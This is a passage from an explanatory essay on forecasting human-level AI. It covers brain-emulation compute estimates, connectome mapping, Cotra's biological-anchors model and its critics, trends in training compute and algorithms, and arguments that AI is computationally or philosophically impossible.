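| 5 | Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 | About 2048 |
| 6 | Also the chemicals in each compartment | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 | About 2061 |
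| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2048 or 2093 | About 2066 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 or 2100 | About 2070 |
| 9 | Also where those complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 2063 or 2119 | About 2084 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 or 2201 | About 2141 |

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* gives no figures for levels 1 and 2, which describe whole brain regions and their functions, or for level 11, which follows quantum effects. Its figure for level 4 is probably ten times too low, because it assumes 10¹⁵ connections, 10 FLOP per update and 10³ updates a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Correcting this makes the projected dates for level 4 about four to six years later.

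In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected level 4, 5 or 6 to be enough. Two were more optimistic, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. Level 6 takes ten million times as much computation as level 4, which delays the date by 25 years on the supercomputer trend and by 45 years on the trend in ordinary computers. All three levels take far more than Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for matching what the brain can do, because an emulation has to include every detail that might matter.

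A bigger budget helps more here than for Kurzweil's billionfold threshold. A billion dollars buys a thousand times as much computing power as a million, which makes each future date in the last column about 13 years earlier, or about 2035 for level 5. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulations should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is enough. But all these dates mark only when someone could afford to run a model, assuming that somebody has already scanned a brain and worked out what the scan means.

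### Maps of worms, flies and mice

A connectome is a complete map of a nervous system's connections. Biologists published the first in 1986, for a roundworm about a millimetre long. In October 2024 the international group FlyWire published the first connectome of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 50 million synapses. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which contains about 523 million synapses. The researchers had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare it with the wiring.

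| | Neurons | The human brain has | Map of the connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | 280 million times as many | 1986 |
| Fruit fly brain | About 139,000 | 600,000 times as many | 2024 |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | About 80,000 | 1 million times as many | 2025, partly checked by hand |
| Whole mouse brain | 70 million | 1,200 times as many | None |
| Human brain | 86 billion | | None |

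The mouse sample is about a five-hundredth of one mouse brain by volume, and many of its fibres lead to neurons outside the sample. Its images fill about 1.6 petabytes. A human brain is more than a million times as large as the sample, so imaging it in the same way would produce about two zettabytes (2 × 10²¹ bytes), compared with the one zettabyte that Sandberg and Bostrom had estimated.

Researchers have begun to run models based on these maps. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated nearly the whole fly brain, treating every neuron as the same simple spiking unit. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted neurons that real flies need to begin feeding. This is some evidence that wiring determines much of what a brain does, but the model does not learn, and the tests covered only feeding and grooming. In the same year Janne Lappalainen and colleagues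 took the wiring of the fly's visual system from a connectome. The scan had not supplied the strengths of the connections, so they used machine learning to find them, training the network to detect motion. Many of the simulated neurons then behaved like the real ones.

The roundworm shows that a complete wiring diagram may not be enough to emulate a brain. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate with existing technology. Yet forty years after the worm's wiring diagram was published, no model reproduces the animal's full range of behaviour. Forecasts for larger brains have been less accurate still. Henry Markram, who directed the Blue Brain Project's simulation of rodent brain tissue, said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union later put roughly a billion euros into a related project, which produced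 useful tools and data but no such brain.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) is the first full reassessment of the field since the roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom, who named computing power and money for scanning as the most likely obstacles. According to the report's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main obstacle is now a lack of experimental data. A wiring map is static, and a model also needs recordings of the neurons at work. Nobody has yet recorded the activity of an entire brain at the level of single cells, even in the worm or the fly.

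The capacity to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, while the computing speed that $1,000 buys has grown about 180-fold per decade since 1990. Even if biologists could record a whole fly brain today, fivefold growth per decade would take about 80 years to cover the 600,000-fold difference in neurons between fly and human. The actual time could be shorter, because researchers may be able to extrapolate from partial recordings, and a rich funder could speed up a field so small that its specialists would fit into one workshop room. Still, cheaper computers alone will not bring brain emulation much closer, because it also depends on collecting this data.

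Mapping costs are falling faster. The summary puts them at about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and projects about $1 by 2030. At that price, a human connectome would cost about $86 billion. The Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, was much less hopeful in 2023. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, it estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the software's tracing errors. That is about $100–300 per neuron, nearly all of it for proofreading. Better AI could remove much of this cost, but the imaging would still take time. Wellcome expected 20 electron microscopes to take about five years to image one mouse brain. A human brain is about 3,000 times as large, so imaging one in ten years would take 30,000 microscopes working at the same speed.

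According to the summary, models of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, should be possible within the decade for somewhat over $100 million. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away". The institute, which Paul Allen founded, took part in the 2025 report.

### What trained neural networks change

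Allen and Greaves were too quick to dismiss building intelligent software from scratch. Developers train today's language models to predict text, without writing down how thinking works. The resulting models write software, translate and prove theorems, although their developers cannot explain most of what goes on inside them. These abilities, at least, did not require a scientific understanding of cognition first, and neither did the evolution of human intelligence.

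Protein folding is a smaller example of the same thing. Myers had called the step from a protein's sequence to its folded shape an unsolved problem at the start of Kurzweil's path. In 2020 AlphaFold, a neural network from DeepMind, predicted many of these shapes nearly as accurately as laboratory experiments. It had learned from known structures, without a complete theory of folding. Myers was right, however, in his actual prediction that no computer would derive all of a protein's functions from its sequence by 2020.

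Trained networks also fit one part of Kurzweil's argument about the genome. The program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the finished model, which gets most of its content from data. A short set of instructions can produce a very complicated system if that system can learn. Trained networks fit less well with his expectation that insights from the brain would speed up AI, and he conceded in his reply to Allen that much of the field had advanced without them. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, he will have been right about the date, but largely for a different reason from the one he gave.

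The abilities machines still lack may be the ones that require a theory of cognition. This is a narrower claim than Allen and Greaves made, and defending it would take an example of an ability that more training cannot supply. Allen and Greaves also thought the complexity brake would slow AI research itself, which could happen if each improvement takes more work than the last. Neither possibility means that human-level AI must wait for advances in neuroscience.

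The success of language models is not evidence that brains will be copied soon. A language model that writes like a particular person contains no information about that person's synapses, which only a scan could supply. Human-level AI might eventually bring emulation closer by designing faster microscopes and running the laboratories, but emulation would then be a result of human-level AI, so its difficulty could not delay the singularity. Kurzweil's expectation that people will copy their minds into machines therefore needs a separate date.

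## How much computation does it take to train a machine to human level?

Hardware fast enough to run a human-level program may already be affordable, but training the program would take far more computation than running it. Forecasters therefore now ask when a brain-sized system will be cheap to train, rather than when it will be cheap to run.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known estimate of this kind. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, which had also published Carlsmith's report. Her anchors are amounts of computation based on how living things acquired human intelligence. "TAI" is transformative AI, which she defined in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast, at about 30 percent a year instead of 3. Her dates are therefore for AI with that effect, not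 for a singularity or for human-level AI that changes the economy more slowly.

### A lifetime of learning and the whole of evolution

The smallest anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. Cotra assumed that people take about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, to become fully productive:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Cotra did not expect engineers to match this. OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words, which would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read. Babies may also be born with some grasp of faces, objects and language. And Paul Christiano found that human inventions tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts. She settled on a thousandfold increase, to 10²⁷ FLOP.

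She then raised her median again, to 10²⁸ FLOP, by ruling out low values or reducing their probability. In 2019 DeepMind used about 10²³ FLOP, at a cost of about $1 million, to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. If slightly more computation could transform the economy, some company would probably have paid for it already.

The largest anchor is the computation done by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed an average population of 10²¹ animals, each computing about as much as a tiny worm, or 10⁴ FLOP/s. Together they perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s, so in one second they do more computation than AlphaStar's entire training took. Over about 10¹⁶ seconds, the total comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. She thought engineers could probably manage with less, because evolution used far larger populations than it needed and selected among them by a very noisy test.

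### Networks the size of a brain

Cotra put most weight on a different calculation, in which developers enlarge an ordinary neural network until it needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run at human speed. That is ten times her figure for the brain. The network would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Experiments with smaller networks suggested that it would need about 22 trillion training examples.

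The cost then depends on how long each example must be. Cotra called this the effective horizon length, meaning the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. When a model predicts the next word, the answer comes at once. When it learns a profession, it may have to work for a year before anyone can judge the result. She measured this length in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the amount of data a person takes in per second. With a horizon of 32 seconds, training takes

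10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 32 seconds × 2.2 × 10¹³ examples ≈ 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Horizon length was her largest uncertainty, because a model has to learn skills that take seconds as well as skills that take years. If developers devote 80 percent of the training data to the shortest skills, 80 percent of the rest to skills ten times as long, and so on, the average horizon is about 15 minutes. If they devote only 20 percent at each step, it is 4.4 years.

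The genome anchor also assumes a model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but with only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among short genetic recipes instead of among all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact network, because if they could, about $2 million should have been enough to train a mouse-sized model to pick up new video games, and nobody had done it.

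| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | 10% |

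### From an amount of computation to a date

To get a date, Cotra estimated how much computation a developer could afford in each year. Her model then gives the probability that this would be enough. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual guide to her report, she expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's output. Better algorithms would halve the computation required about every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

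In 2020 she assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP, which implies 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025. A billion-dollar training run in 2025 would therefore use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2050 a dollar would buy about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and 1 percent of US output, roughly $500 billion, would buy 2 × 10³² FLOP.

By then, better algorithms could have reduced the medium-horizon requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ to as little as 3 × 10³¹, which a developer could afford. The long-horizon requirement would still be at least 10³⁴, which would be unaffordable, and the evolution anchor's requirement would be even higher. Each anchor also covers a wide range of possible requirements, and even the lower anchors' ranges include some that would be unaffordable.

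The model gave about an 8 percent chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her more aggressive assumptions gave 2040 and her more conservative ones 2090. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compares her inputs with those of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. It finds that much of the difference between their dates comes from how fast each expected computing prices to fall.

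Two years later, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040 in Cotra (2022), *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She gave it a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Her main reason for the change was that AI might only need to automate most AI research, since the resulting systems could then automate the rest of science. Her forecast therefore relied on recursive self-improvement, which the original model had left out.

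This lower bar also made short training horizons more plausible. A model that writes code and tests small changes to AI programs might be useful even if it can't learn unfamiliar skills efficiently. Cotra added an anchor for simply enlarging language models, with a horizon of about one second. She also found that a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed.

### Models have passed the lifetime figure

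Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so outside researchers estimate it from the number of chips, how long they ran and how efficiently. The figures below are approximate.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10²⁴ lifetime figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 10²³ | 0.1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
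| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

PaLM and GPT-4 could not do most of the intellectual work that people do. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a lifetime's worth of computation, about 10²⁴ FLOP, was therefore not enough with the algorithms of 2022 and 2023. The table shows that developers have so far needed much more computation than a brain does, as Cotra expected. It does not show that 10²⁴ FLOP could never be enough, since people manage with that amount, helped by whatever evolution built into them. Grok 4 does not refute Cotra's adjusted estimates of 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP, which are two and twenty times the figure for that model.

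The lifetime figure is also only as reliable as the estimate of the brain's speed. Carlsmith estimates 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by counting signals, which gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP over 32 years, less than was used to train Grok 4. Dettmers's minimum of 10²¹ FLOP/s gives 10³⁰ FLOP, about two thousand times what Grok 4 used.

Cotra's forecast of how much computation developers could afford has held up well. She expected a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, which is close to the estimate for Grok 4, though this was partly luck because she was wrong about prices in 2020. There appears to be no published estimate for any closed frontier model of 2026, and the largest training run so far may be well above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

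### Is biology any guide to engineering?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected biology-inspired timelines in a 2021 essay whose title called them "the trick that never works". He thought brains and AI programs use computation so differently that the amount one needs is little guide to the amount the other needs. He also expected new methods to make calculations based on old methods irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares this to aircraft, which nobody could build in 1900 and many people could build by 1920. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, an earlier article on the dispute, Yudkowsky gave few dates but expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

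Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, defended the method for a narrower purpose in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but argued that the anchors are useful as a rough upper limit on the date. If a method that needs a lot of computation would work by some date, the actual date should be no later, because researchers may first find a method that needs less. This is a weaker claim than a median of 2050, and it still assumes that at least one of the computation-heavy methods would work.

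Astral Codex Ten judges that no new method as big as Yudkowsky expected had appeared by 2026, and that enlarging neural networks has kept working fairly predictably. But Yudkowsky had also argued that progress would be faster than Cotra thought either way, because researchers would look for another method if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s. His expectation of an earlier date looks better now than it did in 2021. His December 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argued that Open Philanthropy had let badly reasoned timelines control its funding. Whether Open Philanthropy chose well is a separate question from whether Cotra's model was useful, and nobody will know how good either forecast of the date was until transformative AI arrives.

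### The spread of the anchors

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra's combined estimate of the computation required spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Even a range that wide is useful if the effective computation available grows quickly. If it grows tenfold every two years, it would take only 26 years to cross the thirteen orders of magnitude between her lifetime and evolution medians. The spread matters more if growth slows, because the higher anchors would then be out of reach.

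For this reason, the blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Astral Codex Ten replied that this was one of several background assumptions, and that the model was still useful because it calculated when the computation would be affordable.

*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, which discusses a review by the economist David Roodman, raises another problem, how to combine the anchors. Suppose that only the lifetime and evolution anchors existed and were equally reliable. If they were two measurements of the same quantity, the best estimate would be halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, near 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and more certain than either. If they were rival theories, the requirement would be near 10²⁸ or near 10⁴¹ FLOP, with almost no chance of being near the midpoint. Cotra treated them as rivals. That seems right,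 because they are different accounts of what training has to reproduce, but it makes her weights largely a matter of judgement.

### Data and feedback as separate requirements

Cotra's model also assumes that developers who can afford the computation will have enough suitable data. A comment on her update cites Nostalgebraist's estimate that only about 3.2 trillion tokens of public text were available, compared with the 22 trillion examples her model required. The supply turned out to be larger, since Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024.

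The requirement has grown too. Cotra assumed that data needs rise more slowly than the number of parameters, but in 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the two should rise in proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need about 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, four hundred times as many as were used to train Llama 3. To get more data, developers can add video and audio, or have models solve problems that a program can check. A much smaller network might also match a brain if it were trained on more data than any person ever sees, in which case the brain's size would be a poor guide to the size of the network needed.

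Feedback from the real world is harder to speed up than computation. If a model has to run a business for a year before anyone can judge its decisions, faster chips will not shorten the year. Cotra suggested that developers could divide long tasks into shorter ones, have people rate intermediate steps, or rely on skills learned in tasks lasting minutes to transfer to tasks lasting days. A venture capitalist, for example, makes many separate decisions about unfamiliar companies, and a model could learn to prepare those decisions without managing an investment for ten years.

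Recent models give some support to this last idea, because they can complete tasks that take people hours. Much of their training consisted of predicting the next token, where feedback is immediate, so their ability to do these tasks strengthens the case for short training horizons. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the shortest horizon is ruled out, since AI can already do tasks lasting seconds but has not transformed the economy. That confuses how long a task takes with how long feedback takes to arrive during training.

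### Faster algorithms and the error in Cotra's date

The original model's largest error concerned algorithmic progress, the reduction over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Astral Codex Ten draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared later data with a successor to Cotra's model by the researcher Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computation, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Crox's figures, from Epoch AI, put the growth at 10.7-fold. Computation itself grew 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms multiplied that by 3.0, whereas the forecasts had allowed only about 1.3 for algorithms.

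The medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is 10¹¹ times GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP. At a constant growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, developers would close that gap in about 20 years. At 10.7-fold a year, they would close it in about 11, reaching the median in 2031. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, the estimated date for AGI was 2030.

This agrees with many current forecasts, but that agreement does not confirm the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines, recalls changing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet at the time and getting a median of about 2030. A critic objected that a model which can produce either 2030 or 2050 mostly reflects what its user already believes. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his beliefs. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, objected more specifically that Cotra used single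 values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved, so her model showed too little uncertainty about early dates.

Cotra said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of programs that recognize images. They found that training a network to match the performance of AlexNet, a leading program in 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, which means the computation needed halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not work directly on a task nobody had yet achieved. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for language models to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

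Estimates differ partly because the gain from better algorithms depends on the size of the model. In November 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements from 2012 to 2023 one at a time in small models. These and other improvements reported in the literature explained less than a hundredfold gain, whereas Ho's estimate implied about 22,000-fold for the same years. Most of the missing gain came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design used in today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so a laboratory with a small budget gained much less from algorithms than the largest companies did.

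Researchers also measure different things. In December 2025 Ho and co-authors put many benchmarks on one scale and found progress that was somewhat faster than in earlier work, but broadly consistent with it. In the same month a quick analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested that the computation needed to catch up with an existing model might fall 60-fold a year. Catching up can take much less computation than reaching a new level of ability, because developers can train a small model on the answers of a large one, though someone must have trained the large model first.

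The next table shows how much computation 2020 algorithms would have needed to match the result of Grok 4's training, if each rate had held for five years.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Gain in five years | Grok 4 in 2020 terms (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption, roughly | 1.3 | 4 | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7 | 13 | 7 × 10²⁷ |
| Ho and colleagues, language (2024) | 2.8 | 180 | 9 × 10²⁸ |
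| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catching up | 60 | 8 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10³⁵ |

In the top two rows, Grok 4 falls short of even the lifetime anchor of 10²⁸. In the last row, it is past the medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra thought most likely. The last row is probably far too high, because it takes a recent rate of catching up to existing abilities and applies it to new abilities over a longer period. Even without that row, the choice of estimate changes the answer more than fortyfold.

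### When training compute no longer measures ability

Cotra's method works best if more training computation reliably produces more ability. Until about 2024, developers used most of their computation for pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. They have since made much more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A modest amount of reinforcement learning on a suitable task can improve a model more than the same amount of computation used for further pretraining.

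The AI safety organization Redwood Research judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that OpenAI had probably not built GPT-5 on a much better pretrained model, which suggests that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning. Outside estimates also suggest that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. Ranking the two by these estimates alone would put GPT-4.5, the weaker model, ahead.

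Reinforcement learning may also bring back the extra computation needed for long horizons. In pretraining, a text of 100,000 tokens provides about 100,000 corrections, one for each prediction. An attempt of the same length at a programming task may provide only one, when a test shows whether the program works. If long tasks need this kind of training, the computation needed for each piece of feedback will grow with the length of the task.

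Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computation when the model runs. A language model with 10¹¹ active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it writes, so a 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the total rises to about 10¹⁶ FLOP, a hundred times as much, but the model's training compute stays the same.

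Andy Jones measured this trade-off in 2021 with programs that play the board game Hex. Ten times more training computation could replace about 15 times more computation during play. At that rate, using a thousand times more computation to produce an answer would be equivalent to about 350 times more training. The ratio may be different for language models, and some tasks may not benefit from longer reasoning. Even so, this gain is small compared with the gaps between Cotra's anchors, and Astral Codex Ten doubts that the change in 2024 explains much of the error in her date.

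There may therefore be no single amount of training compute at which a machine reaches human level. The requirement depends on the algorithm, the kind of training and how much computation users can devote to each task. Some forecasters no longer derive the requirement from biology. The model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) instead uses time horizons, the lengths of task that AI systems can complete, to estimate the effective compute needed for an automated coder. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it.

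## Could the task be too hard for any feasible computer?

Every estimate of training compute assumes that some achievable amount would be enough. Some critics disagree, claiming that learning to behave like a person would take any computer an astronomically long time, that minds are too complex for mathematics to model, or that human insight is not computation at all. If any of these claims is true, cheaper chips will not lead to human-level AI, and predicted dates based on the price of computing are meaningless.

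### Is human behaviour too hard to learn from data?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most mathematical of these arguments in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect error-free examples of what people do in different situations and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program of limited size that responds to new situations as people would. The program only has to do slightly better than guessing, and the method only has to find such a program some of the time.

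In the formal version, a situation s is a string of n zeros and ones. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that a person might show in situation s. A program that picks a behaviour at random lands in Bₛ with probability |Bₛ|/|B|, the number of human behaviours divided by the number of possible ones. Ingenia needs a program A for which

probability that A(s) is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

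The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1/n raised to some fixed power, such as 1/n². If a person might take any of 10 actions out of 1,000 possible ones, random guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time, and a success rate of 1.1 percent could be good enough.

The theorem is that this problem is intractable. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps. If the number of steps instead doubles with every extra bit, n = 100 takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. A machine performing 10²⁰ steps a second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips, would need 400 years. For n = 150 it would need more than 10¹⁷ years, and a machine a thousand times faster could handle only ten more bits in the same time.

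Researchers usually show that a problem is intractable by proving that it is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as it can with a completed sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it could be used to quickly solve every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

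The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The input consists of examples that each pair a string with a zero or a one. Either a small, efficient program can predict every digit from its string, or no small program can do noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to determine which.

If Ingenia had a fast learning method, Ingenia could apply it to these examples and test the resulting program on 100,000 new ones. Guessing would get about 50,000 right, give or take a few hundred. If the program got 51,000 right, a perfect predictor would have to exist. If many attempts did no better than chance, there would almost certainly be no such predictor. This procedure would quickly solve an intractable problem, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

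Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human but behaves differently from people in an enormous number of situations. They think the same is true of single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also think building the abilities separately would not help, because a fast way to combine them would also solve the whole problem quickly.

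### Worst cases and real data

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) objects that the proof uses no facts about human behaviour and requires only that a computer could generate the examples efficiently. The same proof would therefore show that no program could learn to classify the labelled photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition, although a neural network did this well in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

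The theorem shows that every fast learning method fails on some set of examples, but not that it fails on examples of human behaviour. Some of the hardest examples come from cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result. Human behaviour has much more structure. For instance, chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs contain recurring edges and shapes. A learning method can use such regularities, as convolutional networks do with images.

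Many problems are much easier in practice than in the worst case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026), for example, cites a 1992 proof by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of three simple units can fit a given set of data. Developers can still train networks with billions of adjustable numbers, because real data are rarely the worst case and a good fit is enough. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) finds that even the sceptical arguments researchers can state formally are far from proofs, usually because they rely on worst cases or because cognitive science is not developed enough.

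A defender of the theorem could answer that human behaviour also includes the hard cases, since a person can encrypt a message with pencil and paper. Guerzhoy replies that the task may become much easier if the examples include the steps written on the paper. If the examples leave out a secret key, the task may be impossible, but only because necessary information is missing. An AI system could also learn a cipher from its published code instead of working it out from encrypted messages.

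Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. But a proof that it is not would have to define human behaviour mathematically and rule out every learning method that happens to suit it. Children learn it, which is some evidence that such methods exist, though evolution has given them a head start.

No experiment can contradict the theorem, because it describes what happens as n grows without limit. Van Rooij's group also claims that existing systems do not reach even the low standard in the theorem. That claim can be tested on language models, because written text is a form of human behaviour. A model that guessed at random among 50,000 possible tokens would be right about once in 50,000 attempts, while actual models predict the next token of ordinary text correctly at least a third of the time. This contradicts the claim for text, but it leaves open whether models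 can match people in every kind of situation.

Computational complexity might limit superintelligence. Finding the shortest route through many cities is NP-hard, so a much faster computer can solve only slightly larger cases exactly. The essayist Gwern thinks such limits are highly unlikely to keep the effects of AI small, partly because a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionate gain. *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that complexity theory mainly concerns fully general solutions to ever larger problems. Delivery companies do not need such solutions, since approximate methods find routes within a few percent of the shortest.

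### Are minds too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reject human-level AI for a different reason in their 2023 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument, which in shortened form is:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. No mathematical model can reliably predict how a complex system will behave.
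3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human mind in software, which requires such a model.
4. Human-level AI is therefore impossible, and so is a singularity.

As Landgrebe and Smith use the term, a complex system's behaviour depends on more than its last one or two steps, and averaging over space and time loses information about it. They count turbulence among the simplest examples. They compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine and argue that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its errors grow exponentially.

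Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, accepts the first premise for the sake of argument but disputes the other two. Against the second, he points out that the lack of a method today doesn't mean that no method is possible. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop running. Landgrebe and Smith cite this as an example of mathematical impossibility but offer no comparable proof. They say that modelling complex systems would take a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists had ruled it out. Rapaport answers that early humans could not have imagined calculus either.

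Against the third premise, he argues that an AI system needs to achieve results similar to a brain's, but doesn't need to copy the process inside it. Byrnes made much the same argument about neurons. He adds that intelligence doesn't require perfect prediction, since people drive and hold conversations with incomplete knowledge. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, even though a rocket could get there.

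The exponential growth of errors is a weaker objection than it seems, because a machine doing intellectual work only has to behave as some competent person might. A slightly inaccurate emulation of a particular person might soon say something the original would not have said, but another cup of coffee might also have changed what the original said. Similarly, climate models can produce realistic weather for simulated centuries, even though nobody can predict the weather on a particular day next year.

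Landgrebe and Smith's most testable claim is that it is impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network to respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. Language models still make mistakes, but they now hold long conversations on almost any subject, which contradicts the claim that an imperfect model of language is bound to fail. Neural networks have also made useful predictions about the weather, which is a turbulent system. In 2023 DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on past weather, outperformed a leading conventional forecast on most measures up to ten days ahead.

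These results do not show that anyone can predict a brain exactly, but human-level AI does not require that. They also do not rule out a more modest version of the argument, that machines will not become reliable enough to act alone in unfamiliar surroundings. That would be a practical problem, and Landgrebe and Smith have not shown that it would be permanent.

### Does Gödel's theorem put human insight beyond computers?

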